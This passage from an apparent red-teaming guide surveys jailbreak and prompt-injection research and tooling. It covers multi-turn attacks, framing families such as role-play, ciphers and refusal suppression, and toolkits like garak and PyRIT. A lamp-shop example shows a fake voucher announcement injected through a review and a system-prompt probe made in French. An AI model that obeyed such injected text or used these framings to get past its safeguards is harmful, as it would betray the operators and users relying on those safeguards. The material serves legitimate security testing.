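*David vs. Goliath* (2026) directly compared single-message and multi-message attacks by training a model to persuade a tool-using agent to bypass its safeguards. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's peak success rate was 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three. The single-message attacker had a larger text budget but wrote equally short prompts. Extra turns added little, at least in this setting, though a model trained against its target depends less on the replies in any one conversation.

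Researchers have also tried to shorten conversations that already work. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) converted the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues had published into single messages. They used three formats, listing all the attacker's turns as bullet points, as numbered items or inside a short piece of code. Against GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time and the single messages 89.0%. But the 89.0% counts the best of the three formats for each conversation, so the single messages had three tries and the original conversations had one. Individually, the formats beat the original conversations in six of twelve comparisons across four models, and all three did worse on Llama 3 70B. Some tactics, such as telling the model to continue from its own refusal, also needed the conversation.

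Wei and colleagues replayed successful attacks with the earliest messages removed and the rest unchanged. On average, about half of the messages in an attack were enough to reach the same score again. In most of the two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough. The true share needed may be somewhat higher, because they replayed each shortened version only once and took the shortest that worked, which may have succeeded by luck.

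Both studies start with known attacks. Wei and colleagues say that recovering an attack isn't the same as discovering it, since the early turns may have shown the attacker what to ask later. The ferry tester could now get the code by sending message 8 alone in a new chat, but wouldn't have known to ask for a season and a number without messages 4 and 5. The compression results therefore count against the idea that a long conversation gradually weakens the model's resistance, at least for half of its length. They hardly affect the case for chaining as a way to find attacks. They also give testers a reason to try shortening any chain that works, because a short attack is easier to repeat and to add to an automated suite.

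How much the earlier messages matter may depend on the attack. Uchibeke replayed all of the contest's attacks in two forms: the attacker's last message alone and the full sequence. At the three levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the last messages alone led to 10 forbidden payments in 39,324 trials, and the full sequences led to 130 in 37,518. Fake tool results accounted for 111 of the 130. Without them, the full sequences led to 19 forbidden payments and the last messages alone to 9. The comparison is imperfect because a last message may make no sense alone, and the full sequences were written in reply to a different model. Still, an average for multi-turn attacks can hide the difference between one trick that depends heavily on context and many that don't.

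The sceptic's argument is weaker for application chains. The EchoLeak researchers had to find a service that the rule on outside sites allowed, and without it, sending the email a hundred times wouldn't have got the data out. Each layer needs its own bypass, and repetition only helps where a layer sometimes lets the same attack through.

### Defences that read the whole conversation

When attackers spread a request over several messages, the natural response is to check the messages together. Anthropic's earlier safeguard had one classifier for the user's input and another that read the model's output without its context. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the output as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 queries, and 2 in the new one in 226,000.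 The new system's rate is about half the old one's, but with only two weaknesses found, the difference could be due to chance. If the systems were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about one time in four. The time attackers needed also suggests that the new system is stronger. Four attacks got the old system to answer all eight of the exercise's target questions, after an average of 27 hours of work, while the only attack to do so on the new system took 100 hours.

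A defence that reads the whole conversation still needs a way to judge it. Averaging the risk scores of individual messages fails against escalation, where every message scores low, and a patient attacker can lower the average further with small talk. *THRD* (2026) proposes a training-free defence against multi-turn attacks. According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), THRD combines the risk of each turn, the history and an evaluation of the model's response into a single score, which gives older turns less weight. A red-teamer testing such a defence might put several harmless messages between the steps of a chain to find out how long the defence takes to discount the earlier steps. TRACE instead has a model reason about the conversation up to each new message and weigh a harmful explanation of it against a harmless one.

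These defences may still miss an application chain, because the harmful instruction can arrive in a retrieved document. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) therefore argues that a detector has to consider retrieved text as well as the user's messages. Another option is to check the action. Uchibeke reran the contest's attacks with ordinary code that compared each payment's recipient with a list of permitted recipients. At the same three levels, the models made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 trials without the check and none in 69,297 with it, while more than 25,000 permitted payments went through. Uchibeke's company develops this kind of check, and the test covered only payments. But the result is easy to believe, because the code never reads the conversation, so a fake tool result can't affect the check. The code also can't detect fraud that uses a permitted recipient,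 so a tester who encounters such a check should next look at what an attacker could do with payments to permitted recipients.

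## Inventing new framings for a request

A framing is the context or purpose a tester gives a request. Changing it can change the outcome of a single step, even though the request itself stays the same. A customer who wants four rhyming lines despite the lamp shop's ban on poetry can ask for the same four lines outright, as a gift card message, or as something a poet in a story would recite. These framings differ in why the customer seems to want the lines, who seems to be asking, what form the request or the answer takes, and whether the request looks like part of a larger task.

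Framings therefore help show what a refusal depends on. If the assistant refuses the poem but writes the gift card, it was reacting to the word "poem" or to the apparent purpose, and the rule doesn't cover what the developer intended.

### Five families of framing

Fiction and role-play put the request in a world where the forbidden thing is normal, or give the model a character who would do it. The rule against it then seems to apply only to the assistant, not the character. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed got instructions for raising the dead by asking for them as a poem. Another had a model imitate a computer and, whenever an imaginary website failed to load, told the model to imagine that the site worked.

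A tester can also claim authority or urgency. A tester posing as a customer might say that they manage the shop's marketing and that the printer is waiting, which the assistant usually can't check. Writing style may matter as much as the claim. One interviewee thought models answer better when the user writes like a professor, because badly written questions on the internet tend to get bad answers.

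In the third family, the attacker presents the forbidden act as a required step in a permitted task. The customer asks for a return label and says the form requires a four-line verse. The customer doesn't argue against the rule, and the model may never consider it while handling the return. The program built by Nasr and colleagues found a trick of this kind against Prompt Sandwiching. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) inserted harmful tool calls into legitimate tasks and report that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, was vulnerable 98.8% of the time. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, their paper, doesn't describe the tasks or give the number of trials, so the figure is hard to interpret.

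Red-teamers can change the output format to one that leaves little room for a refusal. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) told the model to begin with a cheerful agreement, to avoid words typical of refusals, or to use no long words, since refusals tend to be in professional prose.

Finally, the tester can disguise the content with synonyms, another language, verse or a code such as Base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and a few symbols. This works when the model understands the disguised content but its safety training or a filter fails to recognise it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. Of the 28, 19 involve ciphers, but the researchers chose the set for variety, so this doesn't show how common ciphers are.

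Many attacks belong to more than one family. DAN, a famous early jailbreak, for example, gives the model a character without restrictions and also specifies how its replies should begin.

### Why the catalogues disagree

Researchers have made much longer lists than this one. The longest comes from *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024), which searched public chat logs for jailbreak tactics.

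| Catalogue | Built from | What one entry is | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Dozens of commercial red-teaming projects | A label for a whole conversation | 7 tactics |
| Inie and colleagues | Interviews with 28 people | Something an interviewee described doing | 12 strategies, 35 techniques |
| Jiang and colleagues | 16,854 prompts from two chat logs | A group of similar tactics found in prompts | 5,688 clusters |

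Li and colleagues needed labels that a working red-teamer could apply quickly, so each red-teamer chose one dominant tactic per jailbreak, even if the jailbreak combined several. One tactic, "Request Framing", covers fiction, urgency and emotional appeals. Another, "Direct Request", has no framing.

Inie and colleagues recorded what people said they did, so their list includes techniques that leave the request unchanged, such as regenerating the response, starting a new chat or raising the temperature. It also includes gradual escalation. The total of 35 techniques includes "stop sequences" twice, because it appears under two strategies.

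Jiang and colleagues started with single-turn conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, and kept the prompts that drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 prompts and labelled 35 tactics by hand. They then used GPT-4 to identify these tactics and new ones in all the prompts. This produced 105,438 instances, about six per prompt, which they grouped into clusters. The new tactics included putting a content warning before the harmful part, blaming the model for not complying, and hiding harm in humour. The method can't find tactics that need several turns, such as one of the seven that Li and colleagues list.

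The figure of 5,688 clusters also depends on how much text the researchers searched. One log gave 2,526 clusters and the other 3,903, which suggests that only about 740 were in both. A third log would probably add thousands more, and the clusters are probably so narrow that the same trick, worded differently, can fall into two of them.

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) instead groups attacks by the model ability they exploit, such as completing text, following instructions or generalising to other languages. The right number of categories depends on their use. Seven labels are convenient for a report, 35 techniques are more useful to a tester who has run out of ideas, and thousands of clusters suit a program that picks tactics at random.

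### Two ways that safety training fails

Developers train models on known jailbreaks, yet new framings keep working. Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations in 2023, which researchers still use.

One reason jailbreaks work is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. If the model obeys a harmless instruction to begin with "Absolutely! Here's", a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation. In a test of 32 harmful requests on GPT-4, this instruction worked on 22%, while a control version that required "Hello!" instead worked on 6%. Telling the model to avoid the usual words of refusal worked on 25%, and reversing those rules to encourage apologies reduced this to zero.

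The second is mismatched generalisation. Models learn from a much wider range of text during their initial training than during safety training, so they have abilities that the safety training never covered. GPT-4 could read Base64, but its safety training probably included few examples of refusing requests written in it. Requests in Base64 with an instruction to answer in Base64 worked 34% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand them. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to disguises that a weaker one can't understand. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

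Their results for Claude v1.3 show why training against one family of jailbreaks isn't enough. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play. AIM, a popular role-play jailbreak, got GPT-4 to answer 75% of the requests but got Claude to answer none, and Claude even refused a harmless request in the same role-play. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried got Claude to answer.

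Wei and colleagues couldn't examine how the companies had trained these models, so their evidence for the explanations is indirect. It is also easy to fit one of the two explanations to almost any jailbreak after it has succeeded. Better evidence comes from the new attacks they designed using the explanations. The strongest worked on 94% of the requests against GPT-4 and 81% against Claude, and did about as well on 317 further requests they hadn't seen while designing it. Even so, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for some failures as insufficiently understood.

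### Models that reason about policy first

Deliberative alignment, a newer kind of safety training, seems well suited to this problem. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it as training a model to identify the relevant safety policy and reason about it before answering. A reworded request should be less likely to get past a model that reasons about what the request would produce. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the method outperformed earlier ones.

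In the largest relevant test, reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse, then sent the prose and verse versions once each to 25 models. The average attack success rate (ASR), counted over prompts, rose from 8% for prose to 43% for verse, and it rose for 24 of the 25 models.

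| Model | ASR in prose | ASR in verse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.3% | 67.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.8% | 64.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 5.3% | 39.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers but still did badly, so reasoning alone isn't enough. The thinking version of Kimi K2 did better than the ordinary one. According to Shida and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b has had deliberative alignment, and verse still made it about six times as likely to give an unsafe answer. The developer mattered more than the model's size, but the test can't separate the effect of deliberative alignment from the effects of everything else a developer does.

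It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the verse. Bisconti and colleagues didn't test metre, metaphor and story separately. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) found a similar gap for Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 563 of 1,200 verse prompts and 125 of 1,197 prose ones. But the model that turned the prose prompts into poems was also instructed to make them ask for practical guidance, so some poems may have been more explicit requests than the originals.

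Shida and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b with 70 prompts in seven categories of harm. When they asked for a table contrasting good and bad answers, as if for teaching, the attack succeeded in one category. When they also asked the model to rate its own confidence, it succeeded in five. They believe the extra task left the model less capacity to think about safety. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The attack may instead have worked because the combination was unfamiliar to the model.

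Old framings can also be made to work again. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent revise 47 published attacks, which improved 44 of them. Agents using the resulting collection achieved 80–100% of 50 goals on three recent models within ten queries per goal. Both of Wei and colleagues' explanations therefore still seem to apply. Some developers have made new framings much less likely to work, but a tester can't assume that a model is safe from them just because it reasons before answering.

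### Producing framings on purpose

The easiest method is to combine known tactics. One red-teamer interviewed by Inie and colleagues used a grid, with ten or twenty approaches along one side and characteristics such as age or religion along the other, to see where the model failed more often. A tester of the lamp shop could try each of the five families with each of four forbidden goals, which gives 20 combinations. Combining the families in pairs gives another 40.

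Combining tactics can work better than trying each one separately. Wei and colleagues put three tactics into one prompt: the agreeable opening, the ban on refusal words, and Base64. If the tactics succeeded independently, trying them separately against Claude v1.3 would have worked on about 48% of the requests, but the combined prompt worked on 66%. Against GPT-4, the combined prompt worked on 56%, and separate tries would have reached about 61%. With only 32 requests, neither gap is large. More tactics also make a prompt harder to follow, and the complex combinations failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo. After a success, the tester should remove one part at a time to see which parts are needed. In Shida and colleagues' test, adding an expert role to the table and the confidence rating made no difference, so a tester could drop the role.

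Testers can also draw on their own profession or language. A returns clerk knows what a real complaint looks like, and a translator knows which phrases lose their force in another language. Shoemaker (2025), in *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team*, argues that literary scholars should consider joining red teams because attacks made of language need interpretation. Shoemaker doesn't test this, but some indirect evidence suggests that expertise matters. The red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study had no technical background in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short for questions about biology. Even with unlimited time, they succeeded less often on these questions than on general requests. Li and colleagues suspect that specialists would do better, but the model in that test also had the relevant knowledge removed, which made the task harder for anyone.

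An application's business rules are another source of new framings. The lists by Li and by Inie and colleagues offer little help here because their tactics aren't tied to a particular product. The tester can write down everything the application allows, including exceptions, and look for something forbidden that would qualify. The gift card sonnet is one example. For another, suppose the lamp shop's ten-euro voucher cap applies to each complaint. A customer whose six-armed chandelier arrived damaged could file a complaint for each arm and ask for sixty euros. Those messages don't look like an attack, so a filter wouldn't catch them. The developer would need to fix the voucher rule, since the model applied it correctly.

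A tester can also take on a persona themselves instead of giving the model one. Writing as a retired electrician, a child with homework or a customer furious about a late delivery leads to requests that the tester wouldn't otherwise think of. The automated method PersonaTeaming uses the same idea. The persona's expertise is worth varying too. The benchmark that Bisconti and colleagues used includes both skilled and unskilled users in every category of harm, because a model may respond differently to someone who seems to know the subject.

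### How to tell whether a framing is new

A tester who finds a framing that works will want to know whether it is new. If it is a variation on an old one, the developer may already have a fix that needs only a small extension.

One measure is the distance from known attacks, which a program can calculate by comparing texts. It works well for spotting near-copies, but two very different texts can exploit the same weakness. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, suggest that different types of jailbreak may work through a similar mechanism inside the model, though the evidence is mixed. Small changes can also matter a great deal. Wei and colleagues compared two required openings that differ by a couple of words, and one worked almost four times as often as the other.

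Another measure is whether an attack adds a new cluster to a catalogue. Jiang and colleagues used a related idea to compare attack methods. They calculated how often a method finds at least $i$ distinct successful attacks on a goal in $c$ attempts, and averaged this for $i$ from 1 to $n$:

$$\text{ASR}^{\times n}_{c}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{ASR}@i_{c}$$

With five attacks and 30 attempts, the researchers' own method scored 88.1 against Vicuna-7B, a small open model. AutoDAN, an older method, succeeded at least once on 89.3% of the goals but scored 19.4 because it kept finding the same attack. The ordinary attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show this difference, but the new score depends on how the researchers decide that two attacks are distinct.

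Counting clusters also misses new combinations of old parts. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine older adversarial skills. If so, new combinations should be common and new clusters rare. Ma and colleagues broke 65 of their attacks down into 364 distinct mechanisms and found that the most frequently reused mechanisms didn't consistently belong to the strongest attacks. How the mechanisms worked together mattered more, and a list of mechanisms doesn't record that.

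A third measure is whether a new framing succeeds where known attacks fail. This is the most useful measure to a developer because it identifies requests that existing tests would have missed. But the result depends on which known attacks the tester tries and how many times, since an attack that failed once might succeed on another try. The measure also ignores a new framing if an old one reaches the same goal. For each of Wei and colleagues' 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked, so no later framing could have counted as new by this measure.

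If the developer can change the application, the tester can check more directly whether the new framing relies on the same weakness as the known one. The developer blocks the known framing, and the tester sends the new one again several times. If the new framing stops working, the weakness is probably the same. If the shop bans verse in gift messages and the assistant still puts four rhyming lines on a return label, the label needs its own fix.

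## Starting from public jailbreak and injection toolkits

Testers don't have to invent every attack themselves. Companies, researchers and hobbyists publish hundreds of jailbreaks and prompt injections, often with software that sends them and scores the responses. A toolkit is any such software or collection. Testers can run a toolkit as an automated suite to get a score, or search it for known attacks, called seeds, to rework by hand for a particular application.

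### What the toolkits contain

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares ten open-source tools and six commercial ones. Four open-source toolkits illustrate the main types and have similar parts under different names.

| Job | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo | Jailbreaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply attacks | probes | seeds | plugins | techniques |
| Change or deliver them | buffs | converters, attacks | strategies | techniques |
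| Connect to the application | generators | targets | targets | target profiles |
| Score the responses | detectors | scorers | graders | judge model |

garak, which the chip maker NVIDIA maintains, is a scanner that pairs attacks with detectors. A probe sends prompts that target one kind of weakness, and a detector checks each response for it. Buffs can encode, paraphrase or translate the prompts first. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, and by default collects five responses to each prompt. NVIDIA's sample results compare ChatGPT with an older GPT-3 model on injections in various encodings. ChatGPT did much worse, which fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation.

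Microsoft's AI Red Team built PyRIT, a framework for people who want to script their own attacks. The current version is 1.2.1, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT*. Testers can swap its parts and stack its converters, for example to rephrase a prompt and then put it in a Word document. The target can also be something other than a model, such as Microsoft's example of a storage account, where an indirect injection leaves text for a model to read later. Microsoft uses "seed" to mean either the text to send or the attacker's objective, while some testers use it only for a known attack. Storing the text and the objective separately makes it easier to reuse an attack with a new objective.

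Promptfoo tests applications using plugins, which generate malicious inputs for particular risks, and strategies, which determine how to deliver them, for instance by disguising the text or escalating over several turns. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins in six categories. The user describes the application, and Promptfoo passes the description to the models that write the attacks, so a lamp shop and a bank get different tests. According to Agent Security Index, OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, and the latest release is 0.125.1, from 25 October 2026. Promptfoo has promised to keep maintaining the open-source version.

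Jailbreaker, which the security company SpecterOps released in June 2026, is a tool for manual testing that someone will need to repeat. Gupta (2026), in *Jailbreaker*, writes that manual testing goes wrong when testers forget which prompt produced a response, change the target's settings by accident, or never check what happens without the jailbreak. Trying ten prompts with twenty techniques takes 200 runs, and Jailbreaker keeps each prompt together with its settings, response and score. Gupta presents PyRIT as a set of building blocks and Jailbreaker as a finished workflow, but the difference is smaller than that suggests because PyRIT now has its own graphical interface for manual testing.

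Testers can also start from loose collections of prompts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, gathered 448 jailbreaks from forums, chat groups and code repositories, leaving out those that forum users had voted down. A prompt from a forum may come with no record of when it worked or on which model. Commercial collections are better documented. Thal (2026), in *The 0DIN Threat Feed, Live Inside Microsoft PyRIT*, describes a feed that had more than 1,300 sample prompts in June 2026, each listed with its severity and the models it affects. Subscribers can load the feed into PyRIT. Thal argues that a fixed collection soon goes out of date, whereas the feed returns different data from week to week. That helps a tester who wants recent ideas, but anyone comparing an application before and after a fix needs to save a copy and use it both times.

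The same applies to the software. On 9 November, Agent Security Index listed garak 0.17.1 and PyRIT 1.1.0, and both have had new releases since. If an application does worse in December than in October, the reason may be that the toolkit gained better attacks, so testers should record the toolkit version with the results.

### Connecting to the real application

A tester who wants to use a toolkit on the lamp shop's assistant first has to connect the toolkit to the version that customers use, with its filters, documents and tools in place.

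Connecting a toolkit to the target application can take a while. *LLMHaxor Update* (Walton, 2026) describes the problems a tester at the security firm TrustedSec usually faces. The tester has to maintain a session, obtain access tokens and notice when they expire. Many chat services now stream their replies over WebSockets (connections that stay open), which some testing tools can't handle directly. Some clients also require testing from a machine they supply, where the tester may have no internet access and can't install a toolkit with many software dependencies.

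Walton also warns that if messages have the wrong format, testers may not be testing the layer they think they are. The results can still look reassuring. If the session expires after 300 messages, for example, the toolkit receives the login page from then on. That page contains no poems or vouchers, so the detectors find nothing wrong and the assistant appears to resist every later attack. To catch this, the tester can send an ordinary question through the toolkit, such as how long customers have to return a lamp, before starting and again every hundred messages.

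The tester also needs permission. OpenAI, for example, restricts its managed testing service to code and other assets that customers own or have express authorisation to test, according to OpenAI's *Red teaming*. Even with permission, testing a copy of the shop is safer, because a large sweep could issue hundreds of real vouchers.

### From 1,200 responses to three seeds

Public attacks come with goals unrelated to the lamp shop, so the tester has to supply new ones. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls the application description the most important part of the configuration and recommends adding the company's own rules. For an online shop, it suggests a request for a full refund outside the shop's policy. The lamp shop's tester chooses four goals: a poem, a recommendation for a rival's lamps, the start date of the sale, and a voucher above ten euros.

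Before using any attacks, the tester sends each request five times in plain form. The assistant recommends a rival's lamps in four of the five tries. That goal needs no jailbreak, so the tester reports it and continues with the other three.

The tester then combines 80 attacks from the toolkit with the three goals, which gives 240 prompts, and collects five responses to each. Five responses may be too few. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that when CAISI tried attacks with five malicious tasks on an email agent, the average success rate across tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

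The invented counts below show how the tester might narrow down the results.

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Responses to the 240 prompts | 1,200 |
| Responses that the detectors flag | 31 |
| Real successes among the flagged responses | 12, from 3 prompts |
| Near misses among the other responses | 18, from 7 prompts |
| Different attacks among those 10 prompts | 5 |
| Seeds for manual work | 3 |

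The tester reads all 31 flagged responses. In 19 of them, the assistant refused but repeated words that triggered a detector, for example by declining to issue "a twenty-euro voucher". The detectors wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the 1,188 unsuccessful responses, but 61% of the flags were false because real successes were rare.

Automated scoring also misses successful attacks. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a Promptfoo run against a deliberately vulnerable assistant whose access rules existed only in its prompt. The assistant was scored as resisting the attack in 93.33% of the tests. A manual check then found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. One response made that much difference because there were apparently only 15 tests. With an added strategy that refines each attack, the pass rate was 73.3%, which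 would be four successful attacks instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In an example from NVISO, the grader counted it as a success when the assistant claimed to show the contents of a confidential spreadsheet. The grader took this as evidence that the assistant had retrieved the file without permission. But a model can invent a file's contents, so a tester should check the application's logs for the tool call.

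The lamp shop's tester still has 1,169 unflagged responses, too many to read one by one, so the tester sorts them by wording. Suppose 700 are the same stock apology, 410 are refusals in the model's own words and 59 are neither. The tester reads the 59, along with a random sample of the refusals to check the sorting. Of the 59, 41 are confused or irrelevant and 18 are near misses, where part of the attack worked.

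The 700 apologies probably came from a filter that recognises the attacks, so the model may never have received those prompts. The filter seems to work against these attacks, but more than half of the sweep provides almost no information about how the model would respond to an attack that the filter doesn't recognise.

The ten promising prompts contain several versions of the same attacks. All 12 successes, for example, are poems that came from three versions of one role-play. That leaves five different attacks, and the tester picks three that work in different ways:

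- the role-play that produced poems
- a request to translate the system prompt, which got the assistant to translate the returns rules but not the part about the sale
- a fake announcement of a new voucher policy, which got the assistant to request a twenty-euro voucher that the shop's code rejected

When a sweep produces few leads, testers can also consider where an attack has worked before. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models with indirect injections. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. An attack that has worked on a robust model is therefore a better seed than one that has worked only on a less robust model.

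### Reworking the seeds by hand

The tester tries to keep the part of a seed that makes it work and change the rest to fit the shop. Yu and colleagues examined which parts matter in AIM, the role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues also tested. Changing the name of the model's character made little difference. Removing every description of the character as immoral, or every instruction never to refuse, cut the success rate by almost half. Shortening these statements reduced it less than removing them. Yu and colleagues also found that many versions of DAN differ only in the name of the imaginary AI, so a collection with fifty of them may contain only a few ideas.

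For the translation seed, the tester drops the request for the system prompt, which a filter could easily recognise. Instead, the tester writes in French as a customer planning a visit and asks what is coming up at the shop. In six of ten new conversations, the assistant replies that a sale starts on Friday. The same question in English fails all ten times, which suggests that the shop's protection depends on the language.

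The tester has to change the fake announcement again because the shop's code rejects a twenty-euro voucher. The code doesn't limit the number of vouchers, so the new version promises two vouchers of ten euros each, and this works in the chat. The tester then moves the announcement into a review of a lamp and asks about the lamp from a second test account. In three tries out of ten, the assistant retrieves the review and issues both vouchers. The seed is now part of a chain that an ordinary customer could set off by accident. A public toolkit is unlikely to contain this chain, because it depends on how this shop handles vouchers and reviews.

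Seeds that fail completely can also be worth changing. Yu and colleagues wrote a program that used a language model to repeatedly alter and test prompts. It started with 766 failed prompts and got 729 of them to work. The target models are old, and some of the success must have come from the extra attempts, but the result is a good reason not to discard a seed after one sweep.

### Returning the attacks to the suite

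Once an attack works reliably enough to report, the tester adds it to the automated suite as a regression test, which checks that a fixed weakness stays fixed. Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* automates part of this by adding attacks that previously worked on the same application to the next run. However, it combines old and new tests and keeps only a set number of the most relevant, so an old attack may drop out. If the shop wants a particular attack in every run, the tester should save it as a custom test.

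A test of the voucher chain has to include the review and the second account, because the customer's message by itself is only a question about a lamp.

The number of repetitions also matters. The voucher attack works about 30% of the time, so if the developer's fix does nothing, a single test still has a 70% chance of passing. To get that chance below 5%, the suite has to run the attack nine times, since $0.7^9$ is about 4%. It should also include a few reworded versions, in case the fix only blocks the original text. Even then, a pass is evidence of safety but not a guarantee, as Strands Agents, which publishes software for building agents, warns.

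### What testers gain from public attacks

With a toolkit, testers can run the same attacks on two versions of an application and compare the results, which is hard to do with attacks they made up along the way. Toolkits also cover risks that testers might overlook. For example, garak has probes that test whether a coding assistant recommends software packages that don't exist, a risk that a tester who thinks mainly about jailbreaks may not consider.

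Toolkits also give testers a shared vocabulary. NVIDIA labels garak's probes with OWASP's risk categories and with techniques from a study by Inie and colleagues. Inie and Derczynski also worked on garak. 0DIN bases its categories on the same study. Two testers who use these labels can at least tell whether they have tried the same kinds of attack.

Beginners may benefit the most from public toolkits. Yu and colleagues had 92 people try to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or lower out of 10, and the study calls these 46 people novices. Thirty-nine of the novices began by sending the request unchanged, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. The unchanged request never worked, and neither did the small changes that 21 of the novices tried next, such as telling the model to override its restrictions. A few examples from a toolkit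 would probably have saved the novices some time.

### Anchoring on old ideas

The same study provides some evidence that familiarity with existing attacks narrows people's ideas. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples, to avoid influencing what participants wrote. Participants had unlimited attempts. Half could also use ChatGPT to help write the prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference to their best scores.

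Participants used three approaches: asking directly, imitating existing jailbreaks, and getting help from an AI. Most experts imitated existing jailbreaks, often down to the keywords. Yu and colleagues count 41 of 46 experts and print this as 95.3%, but it is 89%. Some novices came up with similar strategies on their own, but their prompts were more varied. They also found a framing that wasn't in the researchers' catalogue, in which the user needs the fake story to protect somebody. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed response.

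Yu and colleagues suggest that the novices were more original because they had seen fewer examples, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The experts differed from the novices in other ways, and everyone did the same task on one model, which is now old. The experts also did better overall, with more detailed responses and more repeated successes. If they were anchored on old ideas, they still succeeded at this task, but anchoring could matter more to a developer who wants to find unknown weaknesses.

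People can repeat themselves without a toolkit, too. Purpura and colleagues mention that crowdsourced attack prompts can start to follow a template and cover little new ground.

A quick test can also make a good new idea look bad. After the experiment, one participant suggested moving gradually from a harmless request to the forbidden one. Yu and colleagues tried this briefly, and it failed halfway. A month later, Russinovich and colleagues published Crescendo, which escalates in a similar way and is now standard in several toolkits. A tester who compares a rough new idea with a polished public attack may also dismiss the idea too soon.

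### Attacks that no longer work

Developers can also train a model on public attacks or add them to a filter. A sweep with the same attacks then mainly measures whether the application recognises them. CAISI observes that models are becoming more robust to known static attacks, though it doesn't say how much of this comes from training on public attacks and how much from better safety training in general. In either case, old attacks become less useful for finding weaknesses.

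A public collection of attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is. In January 2025, CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) published tests of email agents and other assistants running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent carries out a user's task in a simulated workplace or service and encounters malicious instructions in the data. AgentDojo's strongest attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red-teaming exercise against this model specifically, and the strongest new attack succeeded in 81%.

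The red-teamers had developed the new attacks on a random selection of tasks from one simulated workplace. The 81% comes from other tasks in that workplace, so the attacks weren't just tailored to the test tasks. They also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which simulate travel booking, Slack and banking. The model and the percentages are long out of date, but anyone who had relied on the public attacks would have thought the agents much safer than they were.

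CAISI doesn't say whether the red-teamers used any public attacks as seeds, so the test doesn't show that they would have done better without them. It shows the danger of sending old attacks unchanged. Ma and colleagues' agent improved 44 of 47 published attacks, which is evidence that old attacks can still be good material to rework.

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence of this, although the attackers were AI agents. The agents were given a library of more than 30 earlier attack algorithms and developed new ones for use on models whose weights the attacker can read. Against a safety model from OpenAI, the best new algorithm reached an attack success rate of up to 80% on a set of dangerous queries, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

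The agents' algorithms also succeeded in 100% of prompt injection attempts against a Meta model trained to resist attacks, while the best earlier automated methods reached 82%. The agents had developed the algorithms on unrelated models, where the only task was to make a model produce randomly chosen text, so the algorithms weren't tailored to prompt injection.

These success rates don't show how much of the agents' success came from the library. Human testers who write ordinary sentences also search differently from an agent that tunes an algorithm, and they may become attached to a familiar idea that a program would drop for scoring poorly.

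None of these three studies randomly assigned human testers to work with or without a toolkit, so they can't show whether seeds help people more than they hold them back. It seems sensible to use public attacks as starting material, but not to treat an application as safe because all of them failed. Testers can also write down their own ideas before they open the toolkit, or have one person start without it.

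## How a red-teaming session is organised

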